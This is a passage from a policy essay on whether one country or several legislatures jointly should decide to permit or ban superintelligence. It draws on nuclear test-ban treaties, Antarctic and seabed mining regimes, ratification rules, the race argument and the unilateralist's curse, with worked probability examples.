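If only the House of Lords objects, ministers can still ratify the treaty after explaining why. An objection by the House of Commons makes ratification unlawful, according to the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 Explanatory Notes*, but ministers can then lay a statement of their reasons, which starts another period of 21 sitting days. The Commons must object again in that period to keep blocking the treaty. It could do this indefinitely but has never used the power, according to the Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties*. The procedure does not cover memoranda of understanding,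 which are less formal arrangements between governments. Ministers may also skip it in exceptional cases, which the Act does not define, unless either House has already objected, according to UK Parliament.

People abroad can learn more from an American ratification than from a British one, because the American one normally means that a large majority of senators voted for the treaty, while the British one may mean only that members of Parliament didn't object in time. If a treaty requires a change in British law, Parliament also has to pass an Act, which is better evidence that legislators considered the treaty.

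### A test ban for three and a test ban for 44

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wrote it so that only they had to ratify it before it took effect. They signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it 80 to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October. More than 100 other countries joined, but France and China did not. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

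The low threshold let the three governments stop most of the fallout within months. It also left them in control of the treaty, since any amendment needs the support of a majority of the members, including all three. In 1991 other members convened a conference to turn the treaty into a ban on all tests, but American opposition was enough to block the amendment.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, including those underground. Its negotiators wanted it to cover every country able to build a bomb, so they listed 44 states that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the talks, and required all 44 to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. India was listed despite its objections and refused to sign.

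The treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 listed states. Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of September 2026. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, after both chambers of its parliament approved the withdrawal with no votes against. These nine countries contain almost half of the world's people, so the 179 ratifications cover a much smaller share of people than of countries.

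The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favor and 51 against. Opponents argued that it would make the American arsenal harder to modernize and that other countries could cheat without being caught. No president has brought the treaty back for a vote. The Russian authorities blame the United States for its failure to enter into force, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty not tested by time", 2026).

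Countries have nevertheless mostly behaved as if the ban applied. North Korea is the only one known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, and it last did so in September 2017. In October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary denied that any were planned. The United States had not tested by late September 2026. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny.

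The failure to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) makes suspected tests harder to investigate. The United States alleges that China carried out a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020, but the seismic data are inconclusive. The treaty provides for short-notice inspections to settle such questions, but only once it is in force, as Daryl Kimball explains in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The two governments have instead been discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Governments can restrain themselves without a binding treaty, but any of them can change its mind, and none has the right to inspect another's sites.

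### How Antarctica got a ban instead of mining rules

The countries that govern Antarctica once agreed on rules for mining there, then refused to ratify them and banned mining instead. Seven countries claim parts of the continent, and most others don't recognize the claims. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set that dispute aside and didn't mention minerals. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, the treaty's leading members feared that someone would find oil before there were any rules. In 1977 they agreed to hold off on mining while they negotiated.

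The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, finished in June 1988, would have allowed mining only after two collective decisions, so a national permit alone would not have been enough. A commission of member states first had to agree by consensus to open an area to exploration. A smaller committee for that area could then approve a particular project by a two-thirds majority.

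The convention needed 16 ratifications, including those of every state required to set up its institutions across the whole continent, so each of the seven claimants could block it. In May 1989 Australian prime minister Bob Hawke announced that Australia would not sign. France also turned against it, and the two governments campaigned together for a permanent ban on mining. An Argentine supply ship had sunk off the Antarctic Peninsula that January, spilling fuel, and the *Exxon Valdez* had run aground in Alaska in March. Environmental campaigners used both accidents to argue that no rules could make Antarctic oil safe. Some Australian ministers also disliked giving an international body control over land that Australia claims.

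Nineteen states signed the convention but none ratified it. Governments can block a treaty by not ratifying it, so no legislature had to vote it down. In October 1991 the same group of countries signed the Madrid Protocol, which prohibits all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. All 26 states that then had a vote under the Antarctic Treaty, known as consultative parties, had to ratify it. Japan was the last to ratify, and the protocol entered into force in January 1998.

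The rules for lifting the ban are stricter than those for repealing most national laws. Until 2048, the consultative parties can change it only by unanimous agreement. After that, any of them can call a conference, where a majority of all the members, including three-quarters of the original 26, could adopt a change. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties would then have to ratify it, including all of the original 26. Even then, the ban continues until a binding system is in force for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

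The United States held up the protocol in 1991 because it feared that a single veto could keep it bound, and it obtained a right to withdraw. If a change adopted by a conference hasn't entered into force within three years, any member may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. Nobody can call such a conference before 2048, so no country can leave this way before 2053.

Congress had already passed a law in 1990 banning Americans from mining in Antarctica. It could repeal that law by an ordinary majority, but the United States would still have to obey the protocol's ban. If Britain banned superintelligence without a treaty and Parliament later repealed the ban, no prohibition would remain.

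Requiring every listed state to ratify a treaty can protect people from a dangerous activity or expose them to it, depending on whether the activity is banned or allowed until all the states have ratified.

| Agreement | What it would do | Who had to ratify, or would have to | If one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Ban tests except underground | The three original parties | No ban |
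| CTBT, 1996 | Ban all nuclear explosions | 44 named states | No ban |
| Antarctic minerals convention, 1988 | Permit mining under joint control | 16 states, including every claimant | No mining under the convention |
| Change to the Madrid Protocol after 2048 | Permit mining under a new system | Three-quarters of the consultative parties, including all of the original 26 | The ban continues |

A country that wants to remain free to test nuclear weapons can simply not ratify the CTBT, while a country that wants to mine in Antarctica has to persuade everyone else to lift the ban. If governments want foreign consent to matter for superintelligence, they need to bring a ban into force first and apply a strict ratification rule to lifting it. If the ban needed the same ratifications to take effect, the countries most likely to develop superintelligence could block it.

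Antarctica was an unusually easy place to do this. No company was making money there, no one had proved that its minerals were worth the cost of extracting them, and governments had already held off on mining for more than a decade. By contrast, companies and governments expect enormous gains from superintelligence. The Antarctic group was also small, and Malaysia criticized it at the United Nations throughout the 1980s for deciding the future of a continent without most of the world. The 26 states included China, India and Brazil, but South Africa was the only African member, and most South Africans couldn't vote until 1994.

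### Mining the seabed with one country's permission

The deep seabed also has a joint authority, but the United States never joined it. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national waters is the common heritage of humankind, and no state may claim it. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining there and must share the benefits. In July 2026 it had 172 member states, plus the European Union, Niue, the Cook Islands and Palestine, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

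The United States relies on an older law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine in international waters. Congress meant the law to apply only until a treaty was in place, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Britain, France, Japan and several other countries passed similar laws but later joined the convention. The US Senate has never voted on joining. In 2012, 34 senators said they would vote no, exactly enough to block it, so a temporary law passed by ordinary majorities has remained in use for more than 40 years.

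In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to speed up permits under the 1980 law. QOSHE's *US Deep-Sea Mining Policy Is Eroding Its Pacific Partnerships* (2026) attributes the order to China's restrictions on exports of minerals used in weapons and advanced chips. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, soon applied to mine the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Its seabed holds lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and other metals.

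Mongabay's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reports that by October 2026, companies had obtained or requested American rights in that zone over an area about half as large as the area the international authority had already designated for mining. Some claims overlap areas the authority has reserved to benefit developing countries. No other country is known to accept such applications.

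NOAA has certified The Metals Company's application to explore, an early step toward a license. Two conservation groups sued the agency in September for withholding the documents from the public. In November the company expected a decision on both its exploration license and its mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) describes leases that the government awarded that month, but those are separate because they cover federal waters. Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed on a commercial scale.

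The legal dispute is over whether a country can stay outside the joint system by declining to ratify. At a July 2025 meeting of the authority, an American representative said that as a non-party the United States "is not bound" by the convention's mining rules, and Brazil, France and China objected, Common Dreams reported. The general rule on non-parties supports the American position. The main reply is that joint control of the seabed has become customary law, which also applies to states outside the convention. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed the common heritage of mankind with no votes against, and the United States voted in favor. But the United States never accepted that the declaration gave an international body exclusive control, and it has long treated seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. Leticia Carvalho, the authority's secretary-general,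 has said that any unilateral mining would violate international law. No court has yet decided the question.

In July 2026, members of the authority unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive mandate and discussed asking an international tribunal for an opinion on mining outside the convention. Forty-six countries now support a moratorium or precautionary pause on seabed mining. The authority's council was less firm in practice. Mongabay (2026) reported that it extended an exploration contract held by one subsidiary of The Metals Company while another subsidiary was seeking American permits for the same areas. The authority is investigating whether the company has broken its contracts. Two of the company's subsidiaries challenged the inquiry, and on 18 July the tribunal let it continue but told the authority to respect their right to a fair process.

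Other states may have more influence over the companies than over Washington. Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch company, has agreed to supply the technology and infrastructure for mining under an American permit. Greenpeace argues that the governments concerned should prevent their nationals from taking part. A national permit is less useful if its holder needs ships, equipment or customers from countries that reject the permit. A superintelligence project that depended on foreign chips could face the same pressure.

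The authority's slowness helps the American case. It has been working on its mining rules since 2014 and still hadn't finished them in July 2026, when its council put off further negotiations until March 2027. A company that has waited more than a decade can reasonably complain. But scientists still know little about deep-sea ecosystems, and members who want a pause would say that the authority is right not to permit something it doesn't understand. The delay does harm mainly if mining should go ahead, which the members are trying to decide.

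### What a ratification says about consent

Ratification lets other governments refuse, or demand safeguards or a share of the benefits before they agree. If Brazil's congress debated and approved a superintelligence treaty, Brazilians would have taken part through their elected representatives, which is more than a consultation under the Espoo Convention would give them. The congress's approval still wouldn't mean that each Brazilian had consented.

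Legislators usually have to accept or reject a package that the executive has negotiated, and they may want some parts enough to put up with others. In 1963, President Kennedy won over military leaders and doubtful senators to the Limited Test Ban Treaty partly by promising a vigorous program of underground testing. The United States then conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The 80 senators who voted for the treaty were approving that bargain, so their votes don't show that they all opposed nuclear testing. Similarly, if a parliament ratified a superintelligence treaty to get a trade deal attached to it, the vote would be poor evidence that the parliament thought the risk acceptable.

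Small states also bargain from a weak position. The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if one state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Some developing countries wanted the same rule for economic pressure, but got only a declaration condemning it. A government that ratifies to avoid losing aid or market access is therefore legally bound, but its ratification is weak evidence that it thinks the project is safe.

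Payment is harder to judge. Nauru, a Pacific country of about 12,000 people, sponsors one of The Metals Company's exploration contracts and has a financial interest in mining under the arrangement. That may be a fair exchange. One test is whether the government could refuse and be no worse off than if nobody had proposed the project. If refusing would only mean missing a new source of income, Nauru's agreement is meaningful. It would be much less so if a larger country threatened to cut off money that Nauru already depended on.

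Nauru's agreement would also cover only Nauru. A developer that wanted the appearance of international support could collect ratifications from many small countries, and 50 of them might together represent less than 1% of the people at risk. Counting by population instead would give great weight to some governments that don't hold free elections, such as China's. A legislature's vote can add little under such a government. Russia's legislature approved the CTBT in 2000, when President Putin wanted ratification, and unanimously reversed itself in 2023, after he changed his mind.

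### Consent that a government can take back

Most arms treaties let members leave. The Partial Test Ban Treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Judge Ignacio-Pinto quoted this clause in his dissent in Australia's case against France at the International Court of Justice. He thought it made the ban practically ineffective, and saw it as further evidence that atmospheric nuclear tests were not illegal in general. He asked how the Court could forbid France, which had never promised to stop testing, from doing what countries that had made that promise could lawfully resume.

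He exaggerated the weakness of the ban. None of the three original parties has ever used the withdrawal clause, and a government that gives notice warns its rivals and has to explain itself. Without a right to leave, the Senate might have refused to approve the treaty. But withdrawing often requires much less approval than joining. The United States joined the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 after the Senate approved it 88 to 2, and left in 2002 after President George W. Bush gave six months' notice without a vote in Congress.

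The length of notice required for withdrawal matters most if a country can prepare for the forbidden activity while still a member. Three months gives other governments little time to react if the withdrawing state already has its bombs and test site ready. A superintelligence ban would have the same weakness if members could lawfully assemble the chips and researchers they needed, then give notice and start training when the notice period ended. The notice period would have to be longer than the time needed to build a dangerous system, or the treaty would have to restrict the preparations as well.

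A right to withdraw does little for a country that ratifies a treaty and later changes its mind. Suppose that Brazil ratified a treaty permitting a project, then elected a new government that thought the danger too great. The new government could leave the treaty, but Brazilians would remain exposed for as long as the project continued. They could revoke their consent in practice only if Brazil's withdrawal required the project to stop and the developers could still shut the system down.

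## What can be said for one country deciding alone?

A government that finds treaties too slow to negotiate or too easy to leave could argue that it does not need one. Several arguments support letting its parliament decide alone, and the better ones are based on the interests of people abroad as well as those of its own citizens.

### Freedom to act unless a rule forbids it

States generally don't need permission under international law for what they do at home. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule allowing the prosecution. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. By the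 same reasoning, critics of a country that permitted superintelligence would have to find a rule forbidding it, and no treaty does. Judge Ignacio-Pinto reasoned similarly about the French nuclear tests.

The presumption that a country may decide for itself is valuable, especially to weak countries. Without it, a small state that wanted to legalize a drug would have to convince its neighbors that it had the right to, and most of the challenges would come from the powerful ones among them.

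But the presumption applies only where no rule exists, and the no-harm rule already limits what a state may permit when the danger crosses its borders. The *Lotus* judgment is also an awkward precedent for a developer's government. The president's casting vote decided the case after the judges split evenly. Turkey won because the collision had done its damage on a Turkish ship, although the officer had been on the French one. The court thus let the harmed country prosecute someone who had acted outside it, and Brazil would be closer to Turkey's position than the developer's country would.

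### If saying no also affects everyone

Refusing a technology can also harm foreigners. If the country in the earlier examples shared its cures equally, a parliament that turned the project down would leave foreigners about 17 million expected lives worse off, and they would have had no vote on that decision either. A defender of national authority can therefore ask why a parliament should need the world's agreement to approve the project but not to refuse it.

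A ban can also take away things that people already use. Sanders and Casar's bill forbids any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors describe current models as able to automate research. By their own description, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies build today, and foreign customers would lose them along with American ones.

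The symmetry argument is right that a parliament should count the harm its ban does to people abroad. But that doesn't mean a ban needs as much foreign agreement as a permit, because a mistaken ban is easier to correct. Suppose the cures would save 5 million people a year for 20 years, and a ban delayed them by five years. About 25 million people, or 0.3% of humankind, would die who could have lived. The delay would be justified if researchers used it to cut the risk of extinction from 1% to below about 0.7%. The symmetry argument is much stronger against a ban that nobody uses to make the technology safer, because those people would then die for no benefit.

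This is one reason to prefer a pause to a ban without an end date. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but that a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. A later Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban. Repeal would get harder as researchers changed fields and companies closed, but unlike extinction, that loss is reversible, because a country can train new researchers.

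Permitting and forbidding also differ in what they leave other countries free to do. If Britain banned superintelligence, the United States and China could still build it, and a country that thought the ban foolish could look for the cures itself. If Britain permitted a project that killed everyone, no other country could undo the result. The difference shrinks if only one country can build the technology, because its ban would then bind the world in practice. It also shrinks if the country pressures others into joining the ban, as would happen under both the British and American proposals. The country would then be exercising power over foreigners and would owe them a justification for the ban as well.

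People abroad may also have less to lose from a ban than the example assumes. *the perpetual technological cage*, a LessWrong post by a signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence, predicts that the whole world will share the risks of superintelligence while the benefits go mainly to the United States or China. The author would accept some risk if everyone benefited, but thinks the first countries to build superintelligence would stop others from following, as the first nuclear powers tried to do with non-proliferation treaties.

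### If a rival will build it anyway

The race argument has probably influenced politicians more than any of the others. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that if the West banned superintelligence, research would move elsewhere and China would end up with a monopoly. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* opposes an American moratorium on the similar ground that China isn't slowing down. Unlike the appeal to sovereignty, this argument gives Brazilians a reason to accept another country's decision. They are in danger whoever builds the system, so they should want the most careful builder to do it.

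Some numbers show what the argument needs. Suppose the system would have a 1% chance of killing everyone if a democracy built it and a 3% chance if its rival did. If the rival is certain to succeed, going first cuts the risk from 3% to 1%. If the rival has only a one in three chance of succeeding, holding back carries a risk of

1/3 × 3% = 1%,

so going first gains nothing. If haste raised the democracy's own risk to 2%, the rival would need better than a two in three chance of success before going first made the world safer.

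These sums assume that the rival gives up once the democracy has won. If the rival built its own system anyway, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4%, which is worse than letting the rival build alone. The democracy would therefore have to stop the rival, presumably using its new system. A country strong enough to do that could probably stop anyone else too. People abroad would face a lower risk of extinction, but they would depend on a government they can't vote out.

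Nobody knows whether China would succeed, but it seems to be close behind. According to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a plan for American companies to race ahead of China would gain them only a couple of months. A lead that short makes it plausible that China would soon build the technology too, which supports the race argument. It also leaves the democracy hardly any time to be more careful.

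People have misjudged a rival before. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion. He first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's own project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

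The next premise is that a democracy would build the system more safely. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on their book's website. They hold that humanity understands so little about controlling superintelligence that "it doesn't matter who's in charge". Even if that is too bleak, the premise still depends on how careful the leading democracy is. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, wrote that AI was advancing too fast for researchers to continue safely. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) in The New York Times. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) described the four biggest labs as putting aside years of feuds in nine hours.

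President Trump resisted calls for more oversight, even from AI company leaders, the Associated Press reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). A free press and independent courts may still make an American project safer than a Chinese one, but it is hard to call a project careful when the people leading it say the pace is unsafe. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defense institute, contrasts these leaders with the physicists behind the first nuclear test, who at least calculated the danger beforehand. Nobody has produced a similar calculation for superintelligence.

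Going first might also speed up the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that destabilizing AI developments could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of war between great powers. A rival that watched Congress approve a superintelligence project would have reason to speed up its own work, steal the design or sabotage the project. Racing can also make the leader less cautious. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

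### Is an agreement impossible?

The race argument also assumes that rivals can't agree to hold back together. A White House summit in September 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of that claim. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching announcements from both governments. The American announcement uses the term "Super Intelligence", which is the administration's name for AI in general, so it shouldn't be read as an agreement about superintelligence.

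In November, before Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These measures don't slow either country's AI development, and ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. The two governments can evidently agree on measures that help them both and require little sacrifice, but they haven't tried one that would require either to give up much.

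Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, because they think superintelligence would kill its builders too. Leaders who understood this would have nothing to gain from racing to build it and would want a treaty for their own protection. For leaders who didn't, Yudkowsky and Soares want inspections and, as a last resort, military force. But they concede that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Those odds are within the range that peers quoted in the House of Lords. If governments believe them, fear alone won't keep countries in a treaty, and each side will need ways to check what the other is doing.

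A democracy also can't offer restraint that its own voters and companies would reject. Supporters of a slowdown can point to the more than 100,000 people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence and the several employees of leading AI companies who endorsed the Sanders bill. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, might win some Republican votes. But signatures come from people who already agree, so they are a poor guide to what most voters think. The companies' agreement on safety looked less solid within days. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described how hard it would be to put into practice, and its *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) followed the same week.

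So the race argument could justify going first in some circumstances, such as when a reckless rival was months from success and had refused a verifiable deal. A government that relied on this argument would have to show that such circumstances existed, and the existence of AI companies in China would not be enough to show that.

### Compared with what?

Anyone who doubts that one parliament should decide for the world has to say who should decide instead. A world body would include governments that don't hold free elections, such as China's. Members of the US Congress debate in public, and their constituents can vote them out. It seems odd to call their decision less legitimate than one in which unelected governments take part.

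The use of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council gives this argument some support. Each of the council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues note that the Soviet Union used this power to keep new members out of the UN. More recently, the United States has blocked criticism of Israel, while Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. These governments had allies to protect, though a veto can also reflect an honest view of the common good.

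However, American elections protect a Brazilian only when American voters want what she wants. Those voters want to survive as much as she does, but they may also expect most of the profits from the technology.

The comparison also leaves out other elected parliaments, such as those of Brazil, India and Germany. If accountable bodies should make the decision, that is a reason to involve these parliaments too. Accountability can be a reason to deny unelected governments the power to approve a project, but it is not a reason for one democracy to decide without the others.

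### When waiting costs lives

International bodies can be slow. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty still isn't in force, and the International Seabed Authority has been writing its mining rules since 2014. AI develops much faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason reports that most of the increase came from using AI in the research. By the time 193 governments agreed on a procedure, the systems it covered might no longer be in use.

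Suppose a pandemic were killing a million people a month, and one country's AI project could end it. If that country waited six months for other governments to reply, the maximum in the 2001 articles on prevention, 6 million people would die, or about 0.07% of humankind. If the project carried a 1% risk of extinction, the wait would be worthwhile if outside experts found a way to cut the risk to below about 0.93%. If the risk were only one in 10,000, the expected toll would be 820,000 people, and even removing the risk wouldn't justify the delay. Urgency is therefore a good reason to skip consultation when the danger is small or the other governments could contribute nothing, but a weak one for a project as dangerous as those in the Lords debate.

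Rapid progress is usually a better argument for banning a technology quickly than for permitting it quickly. One parliament can stop its own developers without waiting for other countries.

National legislatures can be slow too. According to Cappelletti, Congress had done little to restrain the AI industry by September. Joint decisions can be quick when few governments have to agree. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect 66 days after it was signed, although the talks before it had lasted years. The people running a joint project can also become impatient. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if an international AI project failed its safety test three times, its leaders would press "go" the fourth time because another postponement would be embarrassing.

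### Why ten careful governments can be more dangerous than one

All of these arguments concern a single government's decision. The situation is different when several governments can each act alone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that any of the 20 most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide that the harms would outweigh the benefits, but the twentieth, the most optimistic, judges the opposite. It goes ahead, in effect deciding for all 20, and the average temperature falls by almost one degree.

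A country that permits a technology every other capable country has refused has probably overestimated the technology's safety or benefits. This is called the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else who could have bid thought the item was worth less. The curse arises even if every government wants only what is best for the world and is as likely to be too cautious as too bold.

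The calculation is short. Let *p* be the chance that a government wrongly judges a dangerous project to be safe, and let *N* be the number of governments able to go ahead. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them proceeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If ten states each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a bad project, the chance that it goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 states it is about 64%. Neither figure is the chance that the project ends in disaster.

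Better national laws would help by reducing *p*, but they wouldn't remove the problem. Even if every country left the decision to an exemplary parliament, the project would still go ahead in the country whose parliament judged it most favorably. Bostrom and colleagues think national laws in general can simply move the unilateralist's curse from individuals to nations.

If only two states could build superintelligence, the chance that at least one wrongly went ahead would be 9.75%. The two-state case may be closer to the present situation, with the United States and China in the lead. The risk is still almost twice that for one state, and it would grow as more countries became able to afford the technology.

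Governments' mistakes are also unlikely to be fully independent, because governments read the same research and may rely on the same safety tests. A flaw in a test could mislead them all. The table compares three cases, with each state's chance of error kept at 5%. In the middle case, all the states follow one shared assessment half the time and judge separately the other half.

| States able to act | Independent errors | Shared half the time | Always shared |
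|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% | 5% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make joint decisions less useful. Suppose ten governments vote on a project that needs six votes, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly voting for it. If they err independently, the chance that they wrongly approve the project is about three in a million. If they all rely on the same test, the chance is 5%, no better than leaving the decision to one of them. The exchange of testing methods between Washington and Beijing could let each country catch the other's mistakes, but if they ended up using identical tests, they would also share the blind spots.

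A defender of unilateral decisions can answer that a sensible government would allow for all this. *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another LessWrong post, argues that the curse doesn't apply to every kind of agent, because those who know they are fallible can act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues agree and calculate how much more cautious they should be. In their model, a project is as likely to be good as bad, and each government's estimate of its value contains a random error of typical size 1. If only one government can act, it should proceed whenever its estimate is above zero. If two can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.

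A parliament could therefore decide alone and largely escape the curse if it asked why other capable countries had held back and demanded much stronger evidence as a result. It would need to know how many other countries could act and whether their caution was sincere. It would also have to resist the race argument that a rival's restraint is an opportunity, since that restraint may be a warning.

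Another objection is that dissidents and mavericks have often brought about progress that most people around them opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although presumably few others with access to them would have approved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. One failure they cite is Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which he thought could do little harm. The rabbits became the country's most hated pest, but Australians survived them. The historical record can't include a mistake that killed everyone, so it is little help in deciding whether to allow that kind of gamble.

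The same arithmetic is a reason not to give every country a veto. If 20 states could each block a safe project, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one would block it 64% of the time. A wrong veto does far less harm than a wrong permit, because countries can vote again on a blocked project. But if the project would have saved 5 million lives a year, blocking it for 20 years would lead to 100 million deaths, more than the 82 million expected from a project with a 1% risk of extinction.

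## How could several legislatures decide together?

Joint authorization means any arrangement in which an activity becomes lawful only when several states, or a body they share, approve it. It covers everything between letting one country decide alone, which can misjudge a dangerous project, and giving every country a veto, which can block a safe project for decades.

### Five legislatures and four voting rules

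Suppose that the United States, the European Union, China, India and the United Kingdom agree that a superintelligence project may go ahead only if enough of their legislatures approve it. Each approves with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. If all five must agree, the chance that the project passes is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If three are enough, we add the chances of exactly three, four and five approvals:

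10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683,

or about 68%.

A low pass rate is useful only if the rejected projects are mostly dangerous. Suppose legislators can sometimes tell safe projects from dangerous ones, so that each legislature has an 80% chance of approving a safe project and a 40% chance of approving a dangerous one.

| Approvals needed | Every project at 60% | Safe project passes | Dangerous project passes |
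|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99% | Nearly 100% | 92% |
| Three of five | 68% | 94% | 32% |
| Four of five | 34% | 74% | 9% |
| All five | 8% | 33% | 1% |

Requiring unanimity instead of three votes cuts the chance of permitting a dangerous project from 32% to 1%, but it also blocks two-thirds of the safe ones. Sponsors of either kind of project can try again later. If a dangerous project came up for a vote every year, and the legislatures judged it anew each time, it would have an 85% chance of passing within five years under the three-vote rule and 5% under unanimity. A joint body therefore needs a rule about when a rejected project may return, for example only after outside experts confirm that there is new evidence.

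These five legislatures would leave out 4.45 billion people, or 54% of humankind, including everyone in Africa and Latin America. They would cover 3.75 billion: about 350 million in the United States, 450 million in the EU, 1.42 billion in China, 1.46 billion in India and 70 million in Britain. China's legislature isn't freely elected, and the other four cover only 28% of humankind. Under the three-vote rule, the American, European and British legislatures could permit the project on behalf of 11% of humankind, even if China and India, with 35%, voted against it.

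### Laws that wait for one another

Joint decisions don't have to take the form of a vote in one room. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Who votes | Majority needed | Who can block | How outsiders are heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching national laws | Each named parliament, on its own law | The usual majority in every named parliament | Any named parliament | No formal way |
| Treaty ban lifted by ratifications | Member states, often after a vote in their legislatures | A number of ratifications fixed in the treaty | Enough members to keep the total too low | By joining the treaty |
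| Agency with weighted votes | Government delegates | A share of the votes fixed in the charter | Any member or group with a large enough share | As observers, if the members allow it |
| World citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot | Set by the assembly's rules | The assembly, but only if its agreement is required | As witnesses, and anyone may be chosen |

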